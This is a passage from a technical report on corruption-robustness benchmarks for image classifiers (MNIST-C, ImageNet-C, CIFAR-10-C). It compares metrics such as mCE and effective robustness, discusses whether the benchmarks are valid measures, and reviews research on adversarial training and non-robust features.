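| ABS | 81.36 | 222 | 234 | 247 | 24.39 (stripe) |
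| Generator | 79.95 | 403 | 497 | 277 | 31.03 (brightness) |
| PGD-A | 78.84 | 387 | 449 | 279 | 44.64 (brightness) |
| PGD-B | 77.55 | 473 | 579 | 289 | 10.36 (brightness) |
| Capsule | 76.14 | 427 | 531 | 269 | 16.31 (fog) |

The capsule network is the worst by mean accuracy, and PGD-B is the worst by mCE and relative mCE. Both fail badly on brightness. The capsule network also loses 69 points on stripe and 83 on fog, which greatly lowers its mean accuracy. But the plain network loses between 7 and 8 points on each of these, so the capsule network's ratios are only about 9 and 11. PGD-B's ratio for brightness is 46, more than half of its total.

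Removing brightness lowers the four highest relative mCE scores from 449–579% to 269–289%, and the capsule network now has the lowest of the four. ABS gets slightly worse because brightness is one of the corruptions it handles well. Its mean accuracy without brightness is 80.2%, tied with the capsule network for the lowest, but it still has the best relative mCE of the five defended networks.

The plain network comes first on every measure, so Mu and Gilmer's main finding does not depend on the formula. The formula does affect the order of the other five networks and the size of the gap, so the same network can be "five times worse" on one measure and "13 points less accurate" on another.

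### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

More accurate networks tend to do better on corrupted images even if nobody has tried to make them robust. In tests by Taori and colleagues, ResNet-18 correctly classified 69.76% of ordinary ImageNet test images and 35.01% of corrupted ones. EfficientNet-B5, also trained without a robustness method, scored 83.11% and 60.28%. A paper that compared only the accuracies on corrupted images could report a 25-point gain in robustness.

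Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on ordinary test data and 75% on shifted data, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but they would call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points rather than 14.

The size of the drop isn't a complete answer either, since a larger drop may be normal for more accurate models. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

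$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy they would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. To estimate β, they take models trained on the standard ImageNet data without a robustness method. They convert each accuracy p to its logit, log(p/(1−p)), fit a straight line that predicts the shifted logit from the standard one, and convert the predictions back into accuracies.

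Suppose the line shows that an ordinary model's odds of being right on shifted data are 4/9 of its odds on standard data. A model with 80% standard accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 9 on shifted data, or 64% accuracy. A model with 90% standard accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. The first imaginary model has an effective robustness of 75 − 64 = +11 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

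Effective robustness is only as reliable as the line used to predict a model's accuracy on corrupted images from its standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues caution that for some shifts the expected accuracy may also depend on other properties, such as architecture, and their figures suggest that it does for corruptions. DPN-98 and a variant of ResNet-50 called FixResNet-50 v2, which they both class as ordinary models, have standard accuracies of about 79%. But DPN-98 classifies 51.82% of corrupted images correctly, and FixResNet-50 v2 only 43.31%. An effective robustness of a few points on corruptions could therefore come from the choice of architecture.

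A method can also raise effective robustness by making the model worse. If it lowers standard accuracy from 80% to 60% and shifted accuracy from 64% to 50%, the same 4/9 rule predicts 40% for the weakened model, so its effective robustness is +10 points. Yet it makes more mistakes on both kinds of image. To catch this, Taori and colleagues define the relative robustness of a modified model f′ as its gain in shifted accuracy over the original model f:

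$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here τ is 50 − 64 = −14 points. (Relative robustness is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the name.)

A useful method needs both numbers to be positive. If τ is negative, users would be better off with the original model, even on shifted data. If τ is positive but ρ is not, the gain is no larger than expected from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. That gain may still be worth having, but it isn't evidence of a new kind of robustness.

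Some real models also fail this double test. Taori and colleagues scored adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on groups of similar video frames, counting a group as correct only if the model classified every frame correctly. The models averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. A ResNet-50 trained with two data augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, passes easily on corruptions. Its effective robustness is +14.2 points, and its average accuracy on corrupted images is 58.29%, up from 41.59% for the standard ResNet-50.

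Neither measure can be calculated from MNIST-C's published table. Estimating β requires results from many ordinary networks, and Mu and Gilmer tested only one. Relative robustness requires comparing each defended network with the same network without the defense, but their ordinary network has a different design from the others. Differences in clean accuracy are less of a concern here, though, because all six networks score between 98.40% and 99.39% on clean digits.

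### Choices built into the average

Weighting every corruption equally gives more influence to types of corruption that appear several times. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise, four blurs and only one change of brightness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how much these corruptions overlap. For each pair, they trained one copy of a network on the first corruption and another copy on the second. They then measured how much of the benefit of training on one corruption a network could get by training on the other instead. A score of 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

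The noises overlapped heavily with each other, and blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped significantly. Laugros and colleagues split the suite into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They compared four networks designed or known to be robust with a standard ResNet-50, and all four improved more on the first group than on the second. One method, ANT, lowered the average CE from 81 to 60 on the first group, but only from 73 to 68 on the second. ANT has a lower mCE than AugMix over the whole suite, about 64 against 66, but AugMix is 3 points better on the second group.

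Laugros and colleagues call the uneven progress a direct consequence of the benchmark's imbalance. Their data do not establish that, since noise and blur may just be easier to fix. Overlap is also not always a fault, because a suite with several blurs may suit a system well if most of the bad images it meets are blurred. A single average hides which case applies, but reporting averages by group easily fixes this. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023), which trains networks on noise-like corruptions, also reports an average that excludes the benchmark's noises.

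Averaging over severities hides information in a similar way. ImageNet-C's severities range "from negligible to pulverizing", as Hendrycks and Dietterich put it, and all five count equally. A network with a 34% error rate on fog at every severity gets the same CE for fog as one with 20% at the first four severities and 90% at the last. The second network would be better where fog is usually light but worse where it is often dense. MNIST-C has only one severity, so it can't distinguish these patterns.

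File format can affect the score even more. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has some JPEG compression on top of its named corruption. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on images with added Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the released files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions of the images.

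Across all five severities, training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by about 27 points (from 40.3% to 67.5%) when the test images were kept in memory, but by only about 4 points (from 36.6% to 40.3%) when they were saved as files. Taori and colleagues treat the two versions as separate tests.

Any mean lets good results offset a very bad one, such as PGD-B's on brightened digits. Reporting the result on the worst corruption exposes such failures, which is useful when a system's operators can't predict or control the conditions it will run in. But that result depends on one corruption at one strength, and a benchmark designer can lower it for every network by adding a harder corruption. For these reasons, the worst result is more useful alongside the mean than in place of it.

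### What to report

The same name can refer to different corruption scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "mCE" for an error rate with no baseline. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which covers pathology images, defines "relative corruption error" as a network's error rate on corrupted images divided by its error rate on clean ones. By that formula, the capsule network scores 39 on MNIST-C, the plain network 12 and PGD-A 13. The capsule network's score is high partly because it makes the fewest errors on clean digits. A paper should therefore state its formula and any baseline it uses.

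The most useful thing a paper can publish is the full table of error rates, for clean images and for each corruption at each severity. Given the baseline's errors, readers can use it to calculate mean accuracy, mCE, relative mCE and the worst case, and they can leave out a corruption that dominates the total. With Mu and Gilmer's table, for example, readers can trace PGD-A's 449% to brightness. Mean accuracy over the corruptions is the safest headline figure on MNIST-C, where the baseline's small errors distort the ratios. On ImageNet-C, it makes sense to report mCE as well for comparison with older work, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. That paper also gives the sources of its AlexNet figures and its version of the data.

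A paper that claims a training method improves robustness should also test the same network without the method, to measure relative robustness, and enough ordinary networks to estimate the robustness expected from accuracy alone. It should list every alteration used in training and report the spread of scores over several training runs, particularly for any score calculated by dividing by a baseline's small errors.

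## Why might a corruption suite measure progress toward robust features?

Every corruption score measures how often a model assigns wrong labels, so researchers who use one to track progress toward robust features need an argument connecting labels to features. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply most of this argument in their ImageNet-C paper, and Mu and Gilmer add to it in their MNIST-C paper. Neither paper sets it out step by step, but it can be pieced together from their remarks.

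### From labels to features

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, even in new combinations. People haven't practised on each combination, so whatever they use to recognize an object must still work under changes they have never seen.

Ordinary test images can't show whether a network relies on robust features. They come from the same source as the training images, so a fragile cue that accompanied an object in training usually accompanies it in the test too, and a network can score highly by using such cues.

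Corruptions destroy some cues and leave others. Noise obscures fine texture, and blur removes it but leaves the overall shape. Fog weakens the contrast between an object and its background, and an elastic transformation bends the outlines while barely affecting colour. A network that depended on one fragile cue would fail on corruptions that destroy that cue. If a network does well on all of them without training on any, a natural explanation is that its features depend on the object, which remains in every version of the image.

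This argument works by elimination, so it gets stronger as the corruptions become more varied. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". But a suite can only rule out reliance on cues that its corruptions disturb. Water behind a boat is still visible in light fog, and adding more corruptions that leave it visible won't reveal that a network uses the water to recognize boats.

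### The practical case for a fixed suite

Before ImageNet-C, researchers chose their own distortions. Some tested networks on noise and blur, others on elastic deformation, and a method's inventors could choose to report only the distortions it handled well. A fixed suite makes such selective reporting harder.

Two failed experiments by Hendrycks and Dietterich show why a broad test helps. The first used stability training, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it. Its inventors had suggested that it also helps with JPEG compression, but it gave ResNet-50 a higher (worse) mCE at every setting Hendrycks and Dietterich tried. In the second experiment, they ran a standard denoising program on the images before classifying them, which raised mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attribute the increase to the program blurring away fine detail in images that had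 no noise. On a test with only noisy images, denoising would probably have looked like an improvement.

Mu and Gilmer also compare corruption benchmarks with work on adversarial robustness, where they say published measurements are "continuously refuted". A network's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit, because someone may find a stronger attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine recently published defences and broke six completely and one partly. Corrupted images don't change after their release, so nobody can later lower a network's score by finding a better attack.

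A corruption suite also takes little compute to run. ImageNet-C requires 75 predictions per photograph, while the attacks that Athalye and colleagues ran took between 100 and 10,000 optimization steps per image. Mu and Gilmer conclude that suites like theirs are a more reliable way to measure scientific progress on robustness. Reliability is a good reason to prefer these suites, but a test can give consistent results and still measure something other than the quality of the features.

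### ImageNet-C and its first results

ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test ImageNet networks. It applies 15 corruptions to each photograph at five severities, for a total of 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich group the corruptions into four families and provide one extra corruption per family for use during development.

| Family | Test corruptions | Extra corruption |
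|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly toward an object, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Where possible, the program varies the corruption between images, so each foggy photograph has its own fog cloud.

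The rules allow a network to train on the ImageNet training set, any other dataset, and standard alterations such as cropping and mirroring, but discourage training on the 15 test corruptions. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others.

The first results, from networks trained only on clean images, are now mainly of historical interest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

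| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

A lower mCE can reflect higher accuracy on clean images rather than more robust representations. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but clean error nearly halved over the same period, and relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, rose slightly to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the drop in mCE and that corruption robustness in itself "has barely changed".

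DenseNets and ResNeXts, two newer designs that combine features from more layers or parallel paths, don't follow this pattern. ResNeXt-50's clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. Because mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, and AlexNet misclassifies 78.9% of the corrupted images on average, that is roughly six or seven more correct answers per hundred images. DenseNet-121 is stronger evidence because it has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite making more errors on clean images, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the improvement.

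Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that the newer networks have "superior representations". They suggested that corruption scores might track later advances in representation learning better than clean error does.

Their results do show that clean error can fail to reveal a substantial difference between networks. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, found the same with other kinds of images. They compared twelve ResNet-50 encoders trained without labels, each with a linear readout trained on ImageNet. On the standard test images, the encoder trained with a method called DINO scored 75.1% and the one trained with MoCo scored 74.4%. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, DINO scored 18.9% and MoCo 24.4%. MoCo also led on sketches, by 26.1% to 19.2%. These test sets contain no corruptions, however, so the study doesn't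 show whether mCE would have revealed the difference.

The meaning of "superior" is less clear here. A readout trained on clean images works better on corrupted ones when it uses ResNeXt-50's features, so the features are better in that limited sense. They may also be more closely tied to the objects in the images, but mCE was the only new evidence Hendrycks and Dietterich offered for that.

In an appendix to their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested features another way. They took networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and retrained only the last layer to sort images into 25 broad types, such as "bird" and "vehicle". They then tested the networks on subtypes that were not among the 1,000 classes. The networks were noticeably less accurate on these than on familiar subtypes, and the architectures hardly deviated from a single trend line. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not compare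 these results with mCE, so they left open whether the same features do best on both tests.

### What makes a benchmark valid?

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with intelligence tests. They can't observe intelligence directly, so they have to justify treating a test score as evidence of it. They call such an attribute a construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

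Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure and measure only that. This is difficult for robust features because the phrase can refer to invariance, to features that keep predicting the label, or to the use of human-like cues. The same score could be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another.

The evidence required also depends on the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, quote a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They distinguish criteria, which researchers can measure directly, from constructs, which they can't. Accuracy on next winter's foggy road photographs is a criterion. If ImageNet-C's fog score predicts it, an engineer can use the score to choose a network without a theory of features.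 A claim that the network has robust features is about a construct. It goes much further beyond the measurement, so it needs stronger support.

Corruption suites face two standard threats to construct validity, both listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). One is construct underrepresentation, where the test covers only part of what it is supposed to measure. ImageNet-C, for example, has no unusual viewpoints or unfamiliar backgrounds. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to what is being measured changes the score. For example, the JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's released files changed the scores for Gaussian noise.

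Researchers can also compare benchmarks with one another. Tests of the same construct should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) studied tests of whether classifiers avoid relying on misleading cues such as backgrounds. The training method that did best on Waterbirds, a popular benchmark, was second worst on NICO++.

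Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for such benchmarks. Ordinary training should produce the failure the benchmark tests for, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with similar ones. ImageNet-C met the first two in 2019, since ordinarily trained networks did badly on it and their scores differed widely.

It is less certain that networks that do well on a corruption suite also do well on similar tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network changes its answer as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18 has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than VGG-19 on ImageNet-C, but its answers flip more often on ImageNet-P (72.8% of AlexNet's rate, against 66.9% for VGG-19). Hendrycks and Dietterich take this to mean that the two suites track distinct concepts. They may be right, but then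 it is harder to treat either score as a measure of robustness in general.

Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Similarly, if ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart rank training methods alike, the cause might be the many corruptions they share. Agreement between ImageNet-C and a test built in a completely different way would be more convincing.

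Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this kind of reasoning to ImageNet. They find that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to rank higher on other image collections, though their absolute accuracy there is often much lower. They therefore recommend drawing conclusions only about rankings. If ordinary accuracy already ranks networks well in many settings, a corruption score has to provide information that accuracy doesn't, as it seemed to do for DenseNet-121.

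### What the argument assumes

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison between an inference and a bridge, which can collapse if a single span fails. The argument for corruption suites rests on at least four assumptions, and they don't all support the same part of it. If the corruptions don't resemble real conditions, for example, a better score might still reflect better features, but those features would be less useful in practice.

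A corruption suite has practical value only if its corruptions represent the image changes that matter in real use. *CNS-Bench* (2025) objects that simple synthetic corruptions don't capture real-world distribution shifts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses four other image collections as its main test and keeps ImageNet-C as a secondary one. Researchers could check whether the corruptions are representative by collecting images that cause trouble in real use, like the dim retinal photographs from Thai clinics. The case for the suite would be stronger if networks with better corruption scores did better on those images than their ordinary accuracy predicts, and weaker if the scores didn't improve that prediction. The answer could vary by application, since noise and blur are a large part of the problem for a cheap camera in a dark room but not for a website that sorts professional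 product photographs.

The network must also not have trained on the test corruptions or on near copies of them. Otherwise a high score may only mean that it has learned those particular changes, as in Mu and Gilmer's training experiments. With a small training set, researchers can remove the suspected near copies, retrain the network and test it again. A large drop in its score would count against the assumption. This is harder with very large datasets. The ImageNet-C rules allow any extra training data, and a big enough collection of photographs will include some that are blurred, snowy or heavily compressed, even if nobody added corruptions on purpose.

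A third assumption is that scores improve mainly through better features. Preprocessing may be another way to improve them. Hendrycks and Dietterich lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 74.5% by evening out the local contrast of images before classification, but they also fine-tuned the whole network on the adjusted images, so its features may have changed as well. A cleaner experiment would keep the encoder fixed. If preprocessing or a new readout could then raise the score as much as a new training method does, the score would be a poor guide to features. The assumption would gain support if encoders with better original scores, once frozen, consistently allowed new readouts to separate classes of corrupted images better, but this would not establish that people use the same features.

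The last assumption is that gains carry over to other corruptions, datasets and tasks. Even if no network ever trains on the suite, researchers who keep the methods that score well on it will gradually fit their methods to its 15 corruptions. Other researchers checked for a similar effect on ImageNet by collecting a new test set in the same way as the original. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, but the networks kept their ranking, and the gap was smaller for the more accurate, more recent ones. If researchers had been fitting their methods to the old test set, the gap should not have shrunk over time, so the more likely cause was a subtle difference in how the images were collected. The equivalent check for a corruption suite is to invent new corruptions after a method has been published and test the method on them. The gain is probably general if most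 of the method's advantage remains, but if the advantage disappears, especially among the newest methods, researchers have probably been fitting their methods to the suite.

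## Does training against adversarial perturbations produce robust features?

Researchers developed adversarial training as a defence against attackers, but it also looks like a way to get better features. It trains a network on the most damaging small changes to each image, so the network can't rely on patterns that those changes destroy. If the remaining features are closer to the content of the image, the network should also cope better with corruptions it never trained on. However, the results conflict. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, but on MNIST-C the adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain network. Knowing which features adversarial training discourages helps explain this conflict.

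### Useful and robustly useful features

The best-known account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that adversarial examples, which are images with an adversarial perturbation added, fool networks because networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature h is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This is broader than the features that one network computes. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

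$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot h(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot h(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A useful feature that fails this second test for every γ ≥ 0 is a non-robust feature.

For example, suppose dogs are labeled +1, cats are labeled −1, and both are equally common. A feature outputs +1 for 90% of the dogs, −1 for 90% of the cats, and the opposite value for the rest, so y·h(x) averages 0.8. If an attacker can lower y·h(x) by 0.3 on every image, the average is still 0.5 and the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 1, the average falls to −0.2, which means the feature points more to the wrong class than to the right one.

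Ordinary training makes no distinction between these cases, since any feature that correlates with the label helps to reduce errors. Adversarial training minimizes a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is, and θ stands for the network's weights. A feature that an attacker can reverse now raises the loss, so the network learns to rely on it less.

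Both the definition of a robust feature and the training method depend on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so "robust" in their results means robust to short perturbations. Neither formula implies that a feature that is robust to short perturbations is also robust to fog.

### Two rebuilt training sets

To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but not the test images. In the first experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

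They then rebuilt every training image x. They took another training image at random and altered its pixels, by gradient descent, until the robust network's representation of it was close to its representation of x. The altered image got x's label. Features that the robust network didn't use should still reflect the random starting image, so they should no longer predict the label. Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's representation.

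The table gives accuracy on the original test images, in percent, without an attack and with perturbations of two lengths.

| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

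The network in the third row never trained on adversarial perturbations, yet it withstood nearly half of the weaker attacks, so some of the robust network's resistance had passed to it through the images. But its accuracy under the stronger attack was only 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for the original robust network.

The second experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training image, the researchers chose a wrong class t and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as t. They then labelled the perturbed image t. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

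With t chosen at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9% of test images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. But when t is random, the perturbation may also make the image look very slightly like class t in ways that survive an attack. A follow-up study cited in the paper found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

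A second version closes the loophole by always moving each class to the next one on the list, so that every dog is labelled "frog". Networks trained on this version scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on the nine ImageNet classes. They must have learned mostly from the perturbations, because a network that learned from the visible content would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero.

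These results separate two of the meanings of "robust" given at the start of the report. The patterns in the perturbations predict the labels of new photographs, but people can't see them. Using these patterns improves a network's accuracy on clean images, so a network that avoids them may lose some accuracy. The adversarially trained network was 4.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images.

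### Are non-robust features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern can help a classifier without being informative in any wider sense. For example, a meaningless mark added to every picture of a dog would help a classifier label dogs. They proposed that a truly useful feature should work for several ways of learning, including ones that don't use labels.

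Following the first experiment above, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 once from a robust network and once from an ordinary one, then trained encoders on each version in four ways. One method used labels, and the others trained the encoder to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They tested every encoder with a linear probe, a linear readout trained on top of the frozen encoder, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on the original images.

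The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images rebuilt from the robust network and 0.307 for those rebuilt from the ordinary network. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" applies a stricter test than the original claim in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", which was that these features predict labels. A pattern can predict labels without helping a network fill in hidden patches, and the relabelling experiment already showed that the features carry over to new photographs. The objection still matters for anyone who wants to reuse an encoder, because a reusable representation should not depend so heavily on how the encoder was trained.

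Li and colleagues also attacked the networks trained on "robust" images with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, accuracy was 3.52% for the encoder trained on labels and 0.23% for the one trained to match altered copies. They suggested that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, which distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. Some change features that any similar network would learn from the data. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit a blind spot in one set of weights.

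To test whether a perturbation really changes an image's class or only fools the attacked network, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of that network from different random starting points. They measured how far the copies' average output moved between the original image and the perturbed one, then divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as they would to a real change of class, while a score near 0 means the attack worked only on its target.

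When the attacker could change each pixel value by 1/255, 64.3% of the successful examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. So very small attacks relied largely on bugs, and larger ones on features. The researchers also repeated the relabelling experiment using examples designed not to affect the copies. The new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8% on the ordinary test images, about the same as guessing. With normal adversarial examples they scored 62.0% and 33.4%, roughly in line with the 2019 results.

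The method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features from the data. The copies might also share quirks of their common design, which the score would count as features. The relabelling results are a useful check, since a quirk unrelated to the labels wouldn't help classify new photographs.

Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation had to be to change the features themselves. The average was 0.013 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the ordinary network and 0.051 for the adversarially trained one. This is fairly direct evidence that adversarial training makes a network's features harder to change, as well as removing blind spots. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work when slightly altered, reduced the number of bugs but left the average perturbation needed to change the features at 0.013.

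The same tests suggest why training on rebuilt images makes a network only slightly robust. Under attacks at 8/255, the network trained on these images was 2.0% accurate, while an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate. More than 90% of the successful attacks on the first network scored above 0.1, so the attacks were mostly changing features. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features through ordinary training, even from images built to exclude them.

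### Robust to which changes?

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the MIT team's paper. In it, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, who had each helped create a corruption benchmark, argued that the paper's main idea was a special case of a problem already familiar from research on distribution shift. Networks learn superficial patterns that predict the label in the training data, and they fail when those patterns change. Small perturbations can change them, as can noise, fog and new cameras. In their view, adversarially trained networks aren't robust in general, because they only rely on different superficial patterns.

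As evidence, they pointed to networks that classify photographs from fine detail alone. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves vary from pixel to pixel and make up its fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on what was left. It picked the correct class out of 1,000 about half of the time, even though the images look almost blank to a person until they are rescaled.

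The MIT team agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of what networks should withstand, and welcomed the high-frequency result as another case of useful patterns that people can't interpret. But they disagreed about how familiar the idea was, replying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would remove, rather than as a sign that the models were using predictive features. They had aimed to show that networks and people rely on different features. The two sides disagreed more about what researchers should do next than about the facts.

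Yin and colleagues also tested how adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity to each frequency. For each frequency, they added a single wave to the CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

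This pattern fits many of the results on CIFAR-10-C. Noise contains far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, and many blurs mainly alter high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low ones. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five severities. The last column is for AutoAugment, which trains on a mixture of image transformations chosen to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because both are in the benchmark.

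| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26 | 87.25 | 93.69 | 96.93 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 82.75 | 92.33 | 78.34 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | 80.17 | 80.46 | 76.21 |
| Brightness | 94.93 | 87.05 | 92.44 | 96.35 |
| Contrast | 82.25 | 77.00 | 57.03 | 95.26 |
| Fog | 89.97 | 72.63 | 71.94 | 94.63 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 77.28 | 80.95 | 82.92 | 86.13 |
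| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | 98 | 64 |

Whether adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10-C depends on the metric. It raised mean accuracy by 3.7 points but made mCE worse. Accuracy improved on eight corruptions and fell on seven. Two of those seven were brightness and fog, on which the ordinary network made few errors. The adversarially trained network made 2.6 times as many errors on brightness and 2.7 times as many on fog. Without those two corruptions, mCE would be 84.

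The adversarially trained network does worse on brightness and fog for different reasons. Its accuracy is only 0.2 points lower on brightened images than on clean ones, so nearly all of its extra errors on brightened images reflect its lower accuracy in general. On fog it loses 14.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary network, so it is particularly weak on fog. Averaged over the whole suite, its accuracy is 6.3 points lower than on clean images, while the ordinary network's is 19.0 points lower. Adversarial training made the network's answers depend less on the corruption on average, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points.

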